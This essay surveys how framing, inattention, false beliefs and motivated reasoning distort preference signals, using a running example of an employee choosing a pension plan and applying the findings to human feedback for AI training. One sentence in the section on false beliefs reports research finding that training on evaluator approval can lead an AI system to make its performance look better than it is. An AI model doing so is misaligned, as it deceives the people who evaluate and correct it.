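Checking whether a person's answers fit together can fail to reveal a frame, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in 2003. They asked business students whether they would buy various products, including wines and a computer keyboard, for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered roughly two to three and a half times as much as those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

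Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". People often have little idea what a product is worth to them in dollars, so an irrelevant number can set how much they offer. But they know how products compare, and they keep their later answers in line with earlier ones. Suppose the number doubles a student's bids on two products from $10 and $15 to $20 and $30. Her bids still have the right order and ratio, and she'll probably repeat them if asked again. No check on her answers alone will reveal the doubling, so an experimenter has to compare them with the answers of people who started from a different number.

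The same thing could happen to Dana. If her enrolment form suggests saving 3% of her pay, she may sensibly plan to save more after a raise and less after having a child, but base every plan on the 3%. Replications of anchoring experiments have often found weaker effects, so the usual size of the effect is uncertain, but checking for consistency would be a poor way to detect even a weak anchor. Comparisons between options are more reliable than stated amounts as long as the anchor affects all the options equally, as it did for the wines. If it inflates the value of only one option, the ranking can change too.

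### Frames in feedback for AI systems

The wording of an AI response can frame how annotators judge it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) used language models to write outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness skewed how often annotators perceived factual errors. Error counts may therefore not be a separate check on overall preference scores, because annotators give both after reading the same assertive prose.

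Hosking and colleagues also found that preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback made models disproportionately more assertive. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so the size of these effects may have changed too. A writer may also sound sure because the evidence is good, so assertiveness counts as framing only when the tone varies while the facts stay the same.

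The annotation screen can have a similar effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) had people compare short routes in a delivery game. A vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The experimenters knew what participants were supposed to want because they had taught everyone these values. A participant could judge a route by its partial return, the number of points it collected, or by its regret, how far its moves fell short of the best ones available. The two measures can rank the routes differently, for instance when one route picks up coins and the other heads efficiently for the goal.

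In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42, the control group, saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but each group's preferences matched the measure it saw significantly better than the control group's did. In a second experiment with ten people per group, training participants to use one of the measures had a similar effect. When people trained on one game and then judged another, only the training in partial return carried over. Changing only the question on the screen also shifted preferences significantly in some settings.

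Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present these interventions as a way to improve training data, because a learning algorithm has to assume some rule by which people judge, and it learns better if they follow that rule. The first experiment mostly supports this, since displaying the matching measure usually led to better learned rewards. In the second, people trained to use partial return gave answers that fitted the assumed rule better, but the rewards learned from those answers still performed comparatively poorly. A good fit can therefore show that annotators followed the interface without showing that the system has learned what they want. With real annotators, researchers can't check the learned rewards against the true reward function because they don't know it.

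### Collecting every signal under opposed frames

A better check is to present the same options in two ways that push in opposite directions and to collect every signal under both. Suppose Dana's employer wants to know how many employees prefer the stock plan, A, to the fund, B. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write two brochures with the same facts, one favourable to A and one favourable to B.
2. Give each employee one of the two brochures at random.
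3. Collect a choice, a stated preference, a rating of each plan and an emotional reaction to each from every employee.
4. For each kind of signal, work out what share of employees it shows favouring A under each brochure.

Each employee should see only one version. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* notes that showing both frames to the same people can make them less susceptible to framing, which would hide the effect the employer is trying to measure. Reframing only the ratings would not be enough, because if everyone had already chosen a plan after reading the brochure for A, that brochure might still influence their ratings.

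This design supplies something that correlations cannot. Let c₁ and c₂ be the average distortions that the two brochures produce in a signal. The average signal is then v + c₁ under one brochure and v + c₂ under the other, where v is now the average value. Subtracting gives c₁ − c₂, so the employer learns how much the choice of brochure matters. The midpoint equals v only if the two brochures push equally hard, which the data can't show. (Whether any brochure could count as neutral is a separate question.)

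Goldin and Reck's method avoids that assumption for choices between two options. Suppose 40% of employees choose A when the brochure is framed against it, and 80% choose A when the brochure is framed in its favour. If the employer had used only the second brochure, it might have found that about 80% of employees favoured A in their choices, words, ratings and feelings, and considered the matter settled.

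Now assume that the brochures never push anyone the wrong way. The 40% who choose A despite the unfavourable brochure would choose it under either one. Similarly, the 20% who choose B despite the brochure for A would always choose B. That leaves 40% who go wherever the brochure points. Among the 60% it doesn't move, the share who choose A is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%.

In general, if a is the share choosing A when the frame is against it and b is the share choosing A when the frame favors it, the formula is a / (a + 1 − b). The employer doesn't need to know which employees the frame sways, and nobody has to answer twice.

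The calculation doesn't show what the other 40% want. Support for A could be anywhere from 40%, if they all prefer B, to 80%, if they all prefer A, so the employer can't tell whether most employees prefer A. If the two shares had been 60% and 80%, it could have concluded that most do, whatever the easily moved employees want. Averaging the results from the two brochures in the original example gives 60%, but this counts each easily moved employee as half a supporter of A.

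The employer can apply the same steps to the other signals after recording only which plan each one supports. If the frame moves all four by a similar amount, their agreement under either brochure alone was weak evidence. A signal that hardly moves will have a narrow range, which gives the employer some reason to weight it more heavily.

### What the method finds in real pension data

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a company that changed its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Participation among new employees was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. By the formula, the default did not affect 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. Conclusions about the whole workforce depend on what the analyst assumes about the other 36.8%.

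| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some employees may move against the default | 35% to 100% |
| Nobody moves against the default | 49% to 86% |
| Nobody moves against it, and those who follow it are no keener to enrol than the others | 49% to 78% |
| Nobody moves against it, and followers and others of the same age, sex, race and pay are equally keen | 75% |
| Nobody moves against it, and within each such group people follow it when they have little at stake | 69% |

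The third row has some support in the data, because groups less affected by the default also tended to like the plan more. The last two rows give single figures only because they rest on stronger assumptions about people whose choices reveal little.

An analyst can learn more about those people by changing how easily the frame sways them. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something like time pressure, which should affect how carefully people decide but not what they want. Suppose extra time changes the shares choosing A under the two frames from 40% and 80% to 45% and 70%. Now 45% of employees always choose A and 30% always choose B, so another 15% have become steady, 5% choosing A and 10% choosing B. Only a third of these newly steady employees prefer A, compared with two-thirds of those who were steady before, so it would be risky to assume that the remaining 25% resemble the original steady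 group.

### How the assumptions fail

The method requires that the frame not change people's real preferences. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is not a frame, because it changes what the person wants. A default could fail this requirement if employees took it as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened at the pension company, because employees it had not automatically enrolled did not change their contributions to match the new default rate. A wine label would also fail if it changed how much the drinker enjoyed the wine.

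The groups who see different frames must also be comparable. Random assignment makes them comparable, apart from chance differences, but the pension company did not use it. Goldin and Reck instead compared people hired before and after the change, relying on evidence that the two groups were similar.

A few contrarians can make the results much less certain. Suppose some employees distrust sales material and choose A only when the brochure is against it. The shares of 40% and 80% are then compatible with 20% who always choose A, 20% who are contrarian and 60% who follow the brochure. Nobody always chooses B, so the employer knows the real preference only of the 20% who always choose A. Support for A could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Even shares of 60% and 80% would no longer prove that a majority prefers A, because as few as 40% might prefer it.

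Goldin and Reck's method assumes that people whom the frame doesn't move choose what they really prefer. For anyone worried about shared distortions, this is the most serious problem, because the assumption fails, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge, when some other bias affects people under both frames. An employee might refuse to enrol under either default because she gives too little weight to her old age, and the method would count her refusal as a real preference. Similarly, Dana might choose the stock after reading either brochure because neither mentions how often single companies fail. Her words, rating and feelings would then support the choice both times.

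## Limited attention and missing information

If both brochures leave out how often single companies fail, Dana may never learn it, or she may know it already and not think of it when she signs up. (People also avoid unwelcome facts on purpose, which is a form of motivated reasoning.)

### Attention weights

Economists model partial attention by giving each attribute of an option a weight. In the version that Gabaix (2017) sets out in *Behavioral Inattention*, a person judges an attribute of true size x as if its size were

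m × x + (1 − m) × d.

Here m is her attention, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and d is the default value that comes to mind without any thought. If d is zero, each attribute counts in proportion to the attention it receives.

Suppose Dana's employer sells her its stock at a discount, a visible benefit worth 3 to her on some scale. The hidden cost is the risk of losing her job and her savings together, worth 5. The plan's real value is 3 − 5 = −2. If Dana gives the risk an attention weight of only 0.2, the plan seems to be worth

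3 − 0.2 × 5 = +2.

She chooses the plan, says she wants it, rates it highly and feels pleased with it. The shared distortion c is the part of the cost she overlooks, (1 − 0.2) × 5 = 4, and it is the same size in every signal. Her signals would become unfavorable to the plan only if her attention to the risk rose above 0.6.

The signals might disagree if they drew on different amounts of attention. If a question about risk on the rating form raised her attention to 0.8, the plan would seem worth −1 when she rated it, and her rating would contradict her choice.

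The perceived cost also depends on what people assume by default. If Dana assumed without thinking that any such plan carries a risk with a cost of 4, she would perceive a cost of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 and reject the plan, even though she paid little attention to the risk. Missing information therefore does the most harm when people assume that an unmentioned cost doesn't exist.

Across the studies Gabaix collected, the average estimate of m is 0.44. At that weight, a buyer treats a $100 ticket with a $20 booking fee as if it cost $108.80 in total. People tend to give the easily overlooked part of a price more attention when it is a larger share of the total.

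### A tax that shoppers knew about

In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) measured how much weight shoppers give to sales tax. A supermarket in Northern California posted prices without the 7.375% tax, which it added at the register. For three weeks in 2006, the researchers placed a second tag showing the price with tax under the original tag on about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories. They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the same store and with sales at two similar stores.

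Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6% relative to the comparison groups. In these categories, a 1% price rise normally cuts sales by about 1.59%. If shoppers had previously ignored the tax altogether, the tags should have cut sales by about 1.59 × 7.375 = 11.7%. The attention weight is therefore

m = 1 − 7.6 / 11.7 = 0.35.

This estimate is fairly rough, and so many new tags might have put shoppers off for other reasons. Chetty and colleagues therefore also studied beer, which carries one tax in the posted price and another that the seller adds at the register. Using changes in state taxes between 1970 and 2003, they found that drinkers responded far more to the tax in the posted price, and estimated a weight of only 0.06 for the register tax. States did not set their taxes at random, but the result held when the researchers allowed for recessions, new alcohol laws and regional trends.

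Ignorance of the tax does not explain these results. Three quarters of the 91 customers surveyed at the supermarket knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer correctly classified seven of eight products as taxable or not. Sales also recovered once the tags came down.

People can also leave the tax out of their answers to questions. Before the experiment, the researchers showed students a photograph of the shelf and asked what two items would cost in total at the register. With the ordinary tags, only 18% came within 25 cents of the right answer, compared with 75% with the new tags. An observer comparing the shoppers' purchases with the students' answers for the ordinary tags would have found that they agreed, because both mostly left out the tax.

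An average weight can hide large differences between people. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, had 2,998 consumers shop online under taxes that varied in size and visibility. They argue that a tax does more economic harm when some people underreact to it more than others. Such differences also affect how to interpret agreement. If every employee gives the hidden risk a weight of 0.2, all of them favour the stock plan. If one in five gives it full attention and the rest none, the average weight is still 0.2, but that fifth correctly opposes the plan in all four signals, and a majority vote would discard their answers.

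### Gaze and moral choice

Psychologists have also tried to influence choices by exploiting where people are looking. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), people heard statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two possible answers on a screen. In the first experiment, a computer interrupted 20 participants once they had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250. Participants chose the answer they had looked at longer in 60% of trials.

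That could mean that people just look at what they already prefer, so the second experiment, with 20 new people, controlled when they answered. The computer picked a target answer at random before each trial, then waited until the person had looked at the target for 750 milliseconds and the other answer for 250 before asking for a choice. People chose the target 58% of the time, and were more confident when they did. In a third experiment, 21 people who could also answer early chose the target 55% of the time, with no significant difference in confidence.

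The main objection is that the primary analysis excluded trials that timed out because the person hadn't looked at both answers for long enough within three seconds. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) explains why Newell and Le Pelley considered this a flaw. Suppose that the timing influences nobody, and that the target is the answer the person already prefers in 50 of 100 trials. People who dislike the target may barely glance at it, so perhaps 20 of the other 50 trials time out. People then choose the target in 50 of the remaining 80 trials, or 62.5%, and the method appears to work.

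Falandays and Spivey repeated the experiment with 56 students, using moral questions that had divided similar students about evenly. The students chose the target 62.7% of the time when the analysis excluded timed-out trials, but only 52.3% when it included them. The second figure was significantly above chance in a simple test, but not in one that allowed for differences between people and questions. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their effect remained when they included these trials, while Newell and Le Pelley found that theirs disappeared.

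*The Power of Attention* describes a preregistered experiment in which 100 people saw the alternatives one at a time, in patterns copied from the gaze of people who had chosen freely. Guiding attention this way changed only 1.19% of choices. Where people look in the last second or two before choosing probably decides some close choices, but it seems a much weaker source of shared distortion than a drawback people never consider.

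### Too much weight on one attribute

People can also give an attribute too much weight because their attention is on it. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) call this the focusing illusion in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student at one of the other universities who shared their values and interests.

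Students in California and the Midwest differed by only 0.01 points in satisfaction with their own lives, after adjusting for demographics. But Midwesterners predicted that a student like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64. Despite their quite different experience, both groups predicted a difference that did not appear in the students' own ratings.

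The students were right that Californians were more satisfied with their winters, by about four points, but they gave the weather too much weight, since it hardly affected how satisfied Californians were with life overall. Students also rated climate as slightly more important when judging someone in the other region than someone in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale). The same focus on climate therefore raised two kinds of rating, so checking one against the other would not have exposed the bias.

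The order of questions can even create agreement between answers. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they'd had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. An analyst who saw only the results with the dating question first might conclude that dating matters enormously to students.

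The students' own ratings may not be the right standard. Schkade and Kahneman accept that the better climate probably makes a real difference to day-to-day experience, which residents may not think of when they rate their lives as a whole. Whether those differences should count is a value judgment.

### False beliefs

The shoppers could state the tax rate when asked, but someone with a false belief would give the wrong figure even when she concentrates on it. If Dana considers the risk carefully but believes it lowers the stock plan's value by 1 instead of 5, the plan seems to be worth 3 − 1 = 2, the same as when she gave the true risk a weight of 0.2. Her signals are the same in both cases, but a reminder would help only if she already knew the true risk.

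In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether one belief can affect several kinds of feedback. In their randomised trial, 211 people helped to plan routes for a cartoon elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. Everyone had the same goal. Nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so nobody could discover whether their belief was true.

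Participants first rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route close to the holes. They then gave three kinds of feedback, in random order:

- In the comparison game, they picked the better of two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to improve it.
- In the off-switch game, they stopped the elf by placing obstacles, which forced it to plan again from there.

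For each game, the researchers scored how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground. The warning shifted feedback towards those routes by about one standard deviation in total. Participants' stated beliefs accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of the shift on maps that looked grassy and 0.33 on maps that looked icy. The effects did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback.

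This is direct evidence of a shared distortion because the researchers changed one cause and kept the goal the same. If they had only observed that participants who made cautious comparisons also made cautious corrections, those participants might have cared more about safety. Random assignment makes that unlikely. A system that assumed everyone understood the ground correctly could conclude from all three kinds of feedback that the warned participants disliked short routes. Shaheen and colleagues point out that switching from one kind of feedback to another would not remove this error.

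Their evidence is stronger for the effect of the instructions than for the role of belief. The researchers randomised what they told people, not what people believed, and measured belief explained only part of the effect. Some participants may have followed what they took to be a hint, or the single question about slipping may have measured their beliefs imperfectly. The instructions were also much blunter than most real misunderstandings, and the researchers didn't collect data on emotional reactions.

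In AI training, evaluators may lack information because of the system they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes how training a system to produce observations that look good to people can lead it to make its performance look better than it is. One proposed remedy is to model what evaluators believe, so that the learning method doesn't treat their errors as preferences.

### Ratings without a preference

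Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had formed one on the spot in another 32%. These percentages don't apply to ratings in general. One annotator who seemed to have no view scored the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the system offered its help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

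Answers like these can be pure noise from one person and still bias an average. Suppose a prompt deserves a harm score of 80, but 30% of annotators have no view and pick numbers evenly between 0 and 100. Their answers average 50, so the overall average tends towards

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71,

however many annotators take part. The guesses centre on the middle of the scale, and the prompt's real score lies elsewhere.

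In comparisons, annotators who choose at random only narrow the margin. Suppose 70% of annotators have a view, and 60% of those prefer response A. If the other 30% flip a coin, A still wins with 57% of the vote. But if they make a directional error, such as all picking B because it is longer, A gets only 0.7 × 60% = 42% and loses.

The bias that Ghafouri and colleagues found in harm ratings may be an error of this kind. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Guesses near the middle of the scale might explain part of that gap. But an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, so the gap doesn't prove that the harsher ratings are correct. A "don't know" option would help separate people without a view from people with an unusual one. Ghafouri and colleagues note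 that offering this option in surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

### Disclosure, correction and experience

The most direct test for a missing fact is to disclose it to a randomly chosen group of people. Dana's employer could tell a random half of its employees how often single companies fail and what workers lose when they do. The other half would receive an equally long statement about something irrelevant, in case any new notice changes behaviour. The employer would then collect all four signals from everyone.

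If the disclosure raises attention to the risk from 0.2 to 1, the plan's apparent value falls from +2 to −2 in every signal. This drop of 4 is the entire shared distortion, provided the informed employees understand the risk and weigh it correctly. Comparing two slanted brochures gives only the difference between their distortions. The disclosure test covers only the facts that someone thought to disclose, so a null result doesn't rule out other omissions.

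When full disclosure is impractical, an analyst can estimate the attention weight by comparing responses to a visible and a hidden cost of the same size. Suppose a visible $50 fee lowers enrolment by ten percentage points and a $50 fee in the small print lowers it by two. The weight is then 2/10 = 0.2. If the stock plan seems to be worth 2 and its hidden cost is 5, the corrected value is

2 − (1 − 0.2) × 5 = −2.

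This correction requires an independent estimate of the hidden cost, and it assumes that people respond correctly to visible costs. Chetty and colleagues make the same assumption when they infer what shoppers want from their choices under fully visible prices. The assumption fails if shoppers also misjudge visible prices, or if the product has other hidden drawbacks.

A weight estimated from a small fee may not apply to a large risk. Chetty and colleagues calculate that someone who spends $1,000 on a good might lose only about $5 by ignoring a 10% tax, because noticing it would have changed her purchases only slightly. The loss grows roughly with the square of the tax, so ignoring a 20% tax would cost her about $20. People therefore have much more reason to notice large costs, though employer stock suggests they don't always notice them.

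Another repair is to ask people again after they have experienced the outcome, when a hidden cost may be obvious. But experience doesn't always teach people to pay attention. Shoppers pay sales tax all the time, yet beer drinkers still underreacted to it when the researchers measured their response over three years. A follow-up question should therefore show people the outcome, for instance with an itemised receipt.

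Asking people later whether they are satisfied works poorly for rare events. Most companies survive any given year, so most employees who hold their employer's stock will report a year later that they are satisfied, whether or not the risk was worth taking. People may also avoid the experience that would correct them. For example, someone guiding an elf past holes who wrongly believes the ground is slippery will keep the elf away from the holes and never learn that the edge was safe.

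### When more information misleads

Disclosure overloads people when it contains more than they can weigh. In Gabaix's example, someone choosing a wine for dinner considers its price and quality but not future income or interest rates. A forty-page prospectus that mentions company failure on page 31 may leave the attention weight at 0.2, or draw attention away from something more important. The employer can check for this by testing whether employees understood the fact and by comparing long and short versions. Even with a single line on a price tag, a quarter of the students got the total wrong.

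A short, vivid disclosure can cause the opposite problem by drawing too much attention to one fact. Schkade and Kahneman warn that "nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." Suppose the risk in Dana's plan reduced its value by only 2, so that the plan's real value was 3 − 2 = +1. A warning that doubled the weight of the risk would make the plan seem worth 3 − 4 = −1. All four signals would then turn against a plan that suited her, and the employer might well mistake this for a successful correction.

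The employer could tell the difference by comparing the effect of the warning with that of a visible fee of the same size. If employees respond more strongly to the risk than to the fee, they are probably giving the risk too much weight. Presenting the risk alongside the plan's other main features, and asking again a few weeks later, would show how much of the response depended on having just read the warning.

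## Motivated reasoning and self-justification

Telling Dana how often single companies fail helps only if she weighs that fact fairly, and she may not want to. Suppose she gave up a safer job to join her new employer. If the company's stock is a bad place for her savings, joining the company may also have been a mistake, so she would want the stock plan to be good.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Directional goals can distort preference signals. Kunda argues that people with such a goal accept the conclusion they want only if they can construct a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that the goal influenced which evidence they used.

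### Building the case

Wanting to reach a particular conclusion can influence how people search for evidence, how hard they scrutinise it and what they remember. Much of the search takes place in memory. Kunda describes experiments that led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. The first group recalled more of their own introverted behaviour than the second group did, and recalled it faster.

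*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) recounts a classic study that shows uneven scrutiny. Students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls against the other team than that team's own supporters did.

Memory can also change to fit a new conclusion. People who had just heard that toothbrushing was bad for them reported having brushed less often in recent weeks than people who had heard it was good for them. They may have searched their memories selectively, but Kunda notes that they could instead have changed their attitude to brushing and then inferred their past behaviour from it.

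A small bias in scrutiny can have a large effect. Suppose Dana starts with even odds that the stock plan suits her and reads ten equally strong facts, five favourable and five unfavourable. Each favourable fact should double the odds, and each unfavourable one should halve them. If she weighs them fairly, they cancel out and she stays at 50%. If she gives the unfavourable facts half their proper weight, they cancel only two and a half of the favourable ones. The odds become 2^2.5, or about 5.7 to 1, which makes her 85% confident in the plan.

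That confidence pushes all four of her signals towards the plan. She can also defend her decision well, since the five facts she relies on are true. Kunda reports a similar pattern in a study where people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They liked their expected date better than the other two, rated that person's personality more favourably, and were more confident in those ratings.

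Evidence limits how far people's wishes can change their beliefs. When Kunda and colleagues led extraverts to think introversion was an advantage, the extraverts described themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts. Motivated reasoning is therefore most concerning when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when nobody knows how a company will do.

### Choosing not to know

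People can also avoid unwelcome evidence altogether. In the basic version of an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split.

In another version, participants could see that the options paid them $6 and $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which made the $6 option better for both people. Participants could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost, but nearly half never did. When the payments were the same as in the basic version, fewer than four in ten participants chose the equal split.

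Someone who takes the $6 without clicking can truthfully say that she didn't know it would cost the stranger anything, and she can feel fine about it. Her choice, words and feelings agree, but they might all have been different if the screen had shown the facts. It is less clear which version shows what people value. Some participants may have skipped the button because they were in a hurry, and some who shared in the basic version may have done so because they worried about what others would think.

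The result matters for anyone who discloses information to test whether people were missing it. If Dana would rather not know how often companies fail, an optional link to the figures will probably change nothing, and her employer might conclude that the risk doesn't bother her. For the test to work, the employer has to put the figures where everyone will read them.

### Taking sides in a lawsuit

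The clearest evidence that one wish can bias several signals comes from an experiment on legal bargaining by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew that they had identical information. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, sets out the procedure:

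1. Each participant predicted how much a judge who had read the same material would award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000.
2. Each stated what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement.
3. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with real money at stake. Both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

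The experimenters varied only when people learned which side they were on. Half the pairs learned before they read the testimony, and the other half learned after they had read it and given both judgements, just before bargaining began.

When people knew their side from the start, those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $18,600 higher than their opponents did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When people learned their side only after making their predictions, the gap was about $6,900, which must be due to chance, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle. Judgements of fairness followed the same pattern. Knowing which side to favour had influenced each participant's prediction, idea of fairness and bargaining, so an observer who compared the three would have found that they agreed.

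The experiment also shows that biased predictions make pairs less likely to settle. In earlier experiments, pairs with more biased predictions had settled less often, but stubbornness could have caused both the extreme predictions and the refusal to compromise. Here the experimenters changed the predictions by changing the timing, and the settlement rate changed too. Once Babcock and colleagues accounted for the differences in perception, the timing no longer seemed to affect settlement.

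The size of the effect is less certain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their sides early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments explained the whole effect on settlement, which fits Kunda's account of uneven scrutiny.

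Legal training does not seem to prevent the bias. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to argue for one side of a Supreme Court case or to play a justice. Afterwards, the students predicted who would win the real case. Of those who argued for the government, 50% predicted it would win, compared with 20% of those who argued against it and 40% of those who played a justice. In most classes, students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

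### Reasons that come after the choice

Motivated reasoning can also follow a choice, because people like to think that what they have done was sensible. In a famous experiment that Kunda discusses, people who told someone else that a boring task had been fun then rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who hadn't praised it rated it about −0.45. This kind of self-justification seems to require that people acted freely and could have foreseen some harm. Dana's enrolment could meet both conditions, and if it does, her later ratings partly reflect the choice they are supposed to check.

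People will even justify choices they never made, a phenomenon called choice blindness. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

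Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing the kind of work that trains reward models. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. Four times, Wu showed each annotator the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why. Annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One annotator had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

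The 91% figure probably overstates how often people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator wrote that the response shown was not the one they had picked, so anyone who noticed but said nothing counted as having missed it. Some explanations drew on the response the annotator had really chosen, and 40% of annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the preferences may also have been weak, since the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Earlier studies found that people noticed between a third and a half of swaps when the subject was their own moral views.

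Still, a developer who reads the annotators' explanations sees what they wrote, not what they privately noticed. Suppose that 10% of an annotator's recorded choices are slips of the mouse. She always gives a supportive reason for a choice she meant to make, and she also does so for 91% of her slips. If she gives a supportive reason for a particular choice, the probability that it was a slip is

(0.1 × 0.91) / (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.2%.

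Reading her explanation has lowered the probability of a slip by less than one percentage point. An explanation is still useful in other ways, such as showing that she misread the question. But someone's ability to defend a choice is very weak evidence that the choice reflects their values.

Asking for reasons can also create agreement. In one experiment Wu cites, researchers swapped people's choices between faces, and the swaps carried over into later choices. In another, secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. If Dana has to explain her enrolment before rating the plan, the explanation may raise her rating. Her employer could avoid this by collecting the ratings first, or measure it by asking only a random half of employees for reasons.

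Choice blindness is not clear evidence of motivated reasoning, because Wu's annotators had no obvious reason to want the rejected response to be better. They may have trusted the page to show their choice correctly, or wanted to seem consistent.

### Different starting beliefs

According to Kunda, the most damaging criticism of early research on motivated reasoning is that people's existing beliefs could explain all of its findings. Suppose another employee starts 85% confident in the stock plan because she has studied the company's accounts. She reads the same ten facts as Dana, weighs them fairly and remains at 85%. Her signals are identical to Dana's, but nothing has distorted hers. Uneven scrutiny can also be reasonable, because someone with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a source that contradicts it.

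This objection doesn't apply to the lawsuit experiments, because they assign roles at random. People who play the motorcyclist and those who play the driver start with the same beliefs on average, so a systematic difference between them must come from the role. Outside the laboratory, though, people choose their jobs and political parties partly because of what they already believe.

The economist Michael Thaler designed a test for such cases in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). A researcher applying it to Dana would first ask for her median estimate of how many companies in a hundred fail within ten years, the number she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose she says 20. She then receives a message that the true number is lower than 20. The message is equally likely to come from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and Dana has to judge how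 likely it is that it came from the truthful one.

By Dana's own estimate, there is a 50% chance that the true number is lower than 20, in which case the truthful source would send this message. There is also a 50% chance that it is higher, in which case the liar would send it. The probability that the source is truthful is therefore

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 50%.

The same calculation applies if the message says "higher". It works whatever Dana believed beforehand, because the message is always relative to her own median. If she trusts "lower" more than "higher", her prior beliefs about company failure can't explain the difference. Thaler used this method on politically charged questions, including some about crime, immigration and climate change, and found that people trusted messages more when they suited their politics.

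The test depends on people reporting their medians accurately. If Dana says 20 but thinks the midpoint is 15, she has good reason to find "lower" more believable. The method measures only bias in beliefs about facts, so it can't show whether someone's values would change if the bias were gone.

It is also unclear whether people show this bias because they want their side to be right. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias", because the effect persists after people have given up their role and no longer have any reason to favour that side. They may instead be fitting the evidence into a consistent story, with their role as the starting point. An observer would see a shared distortion either way. But if people are seeking coherence, giving them a stronger motive to be accurate may not help much.

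### Repairs and their limits

The lawsuit experiment suggests asking people to judge before they know what they stand to gain. Dana's employer could describe the stock plan as a fund that invests in one unnamed company, and collect all four signals before revealing the name. This stake-blind judgement keeps her wish to have chosen the right job from affecting how she evaluates the risk. However, it also excludes any legitimate reason she has for caring which company it is, such as wanting to own part of her employer. The procedure has to come first, because someone who has already spent a month defending the plan to her friends may recognise it and can't easily forget the arguments.

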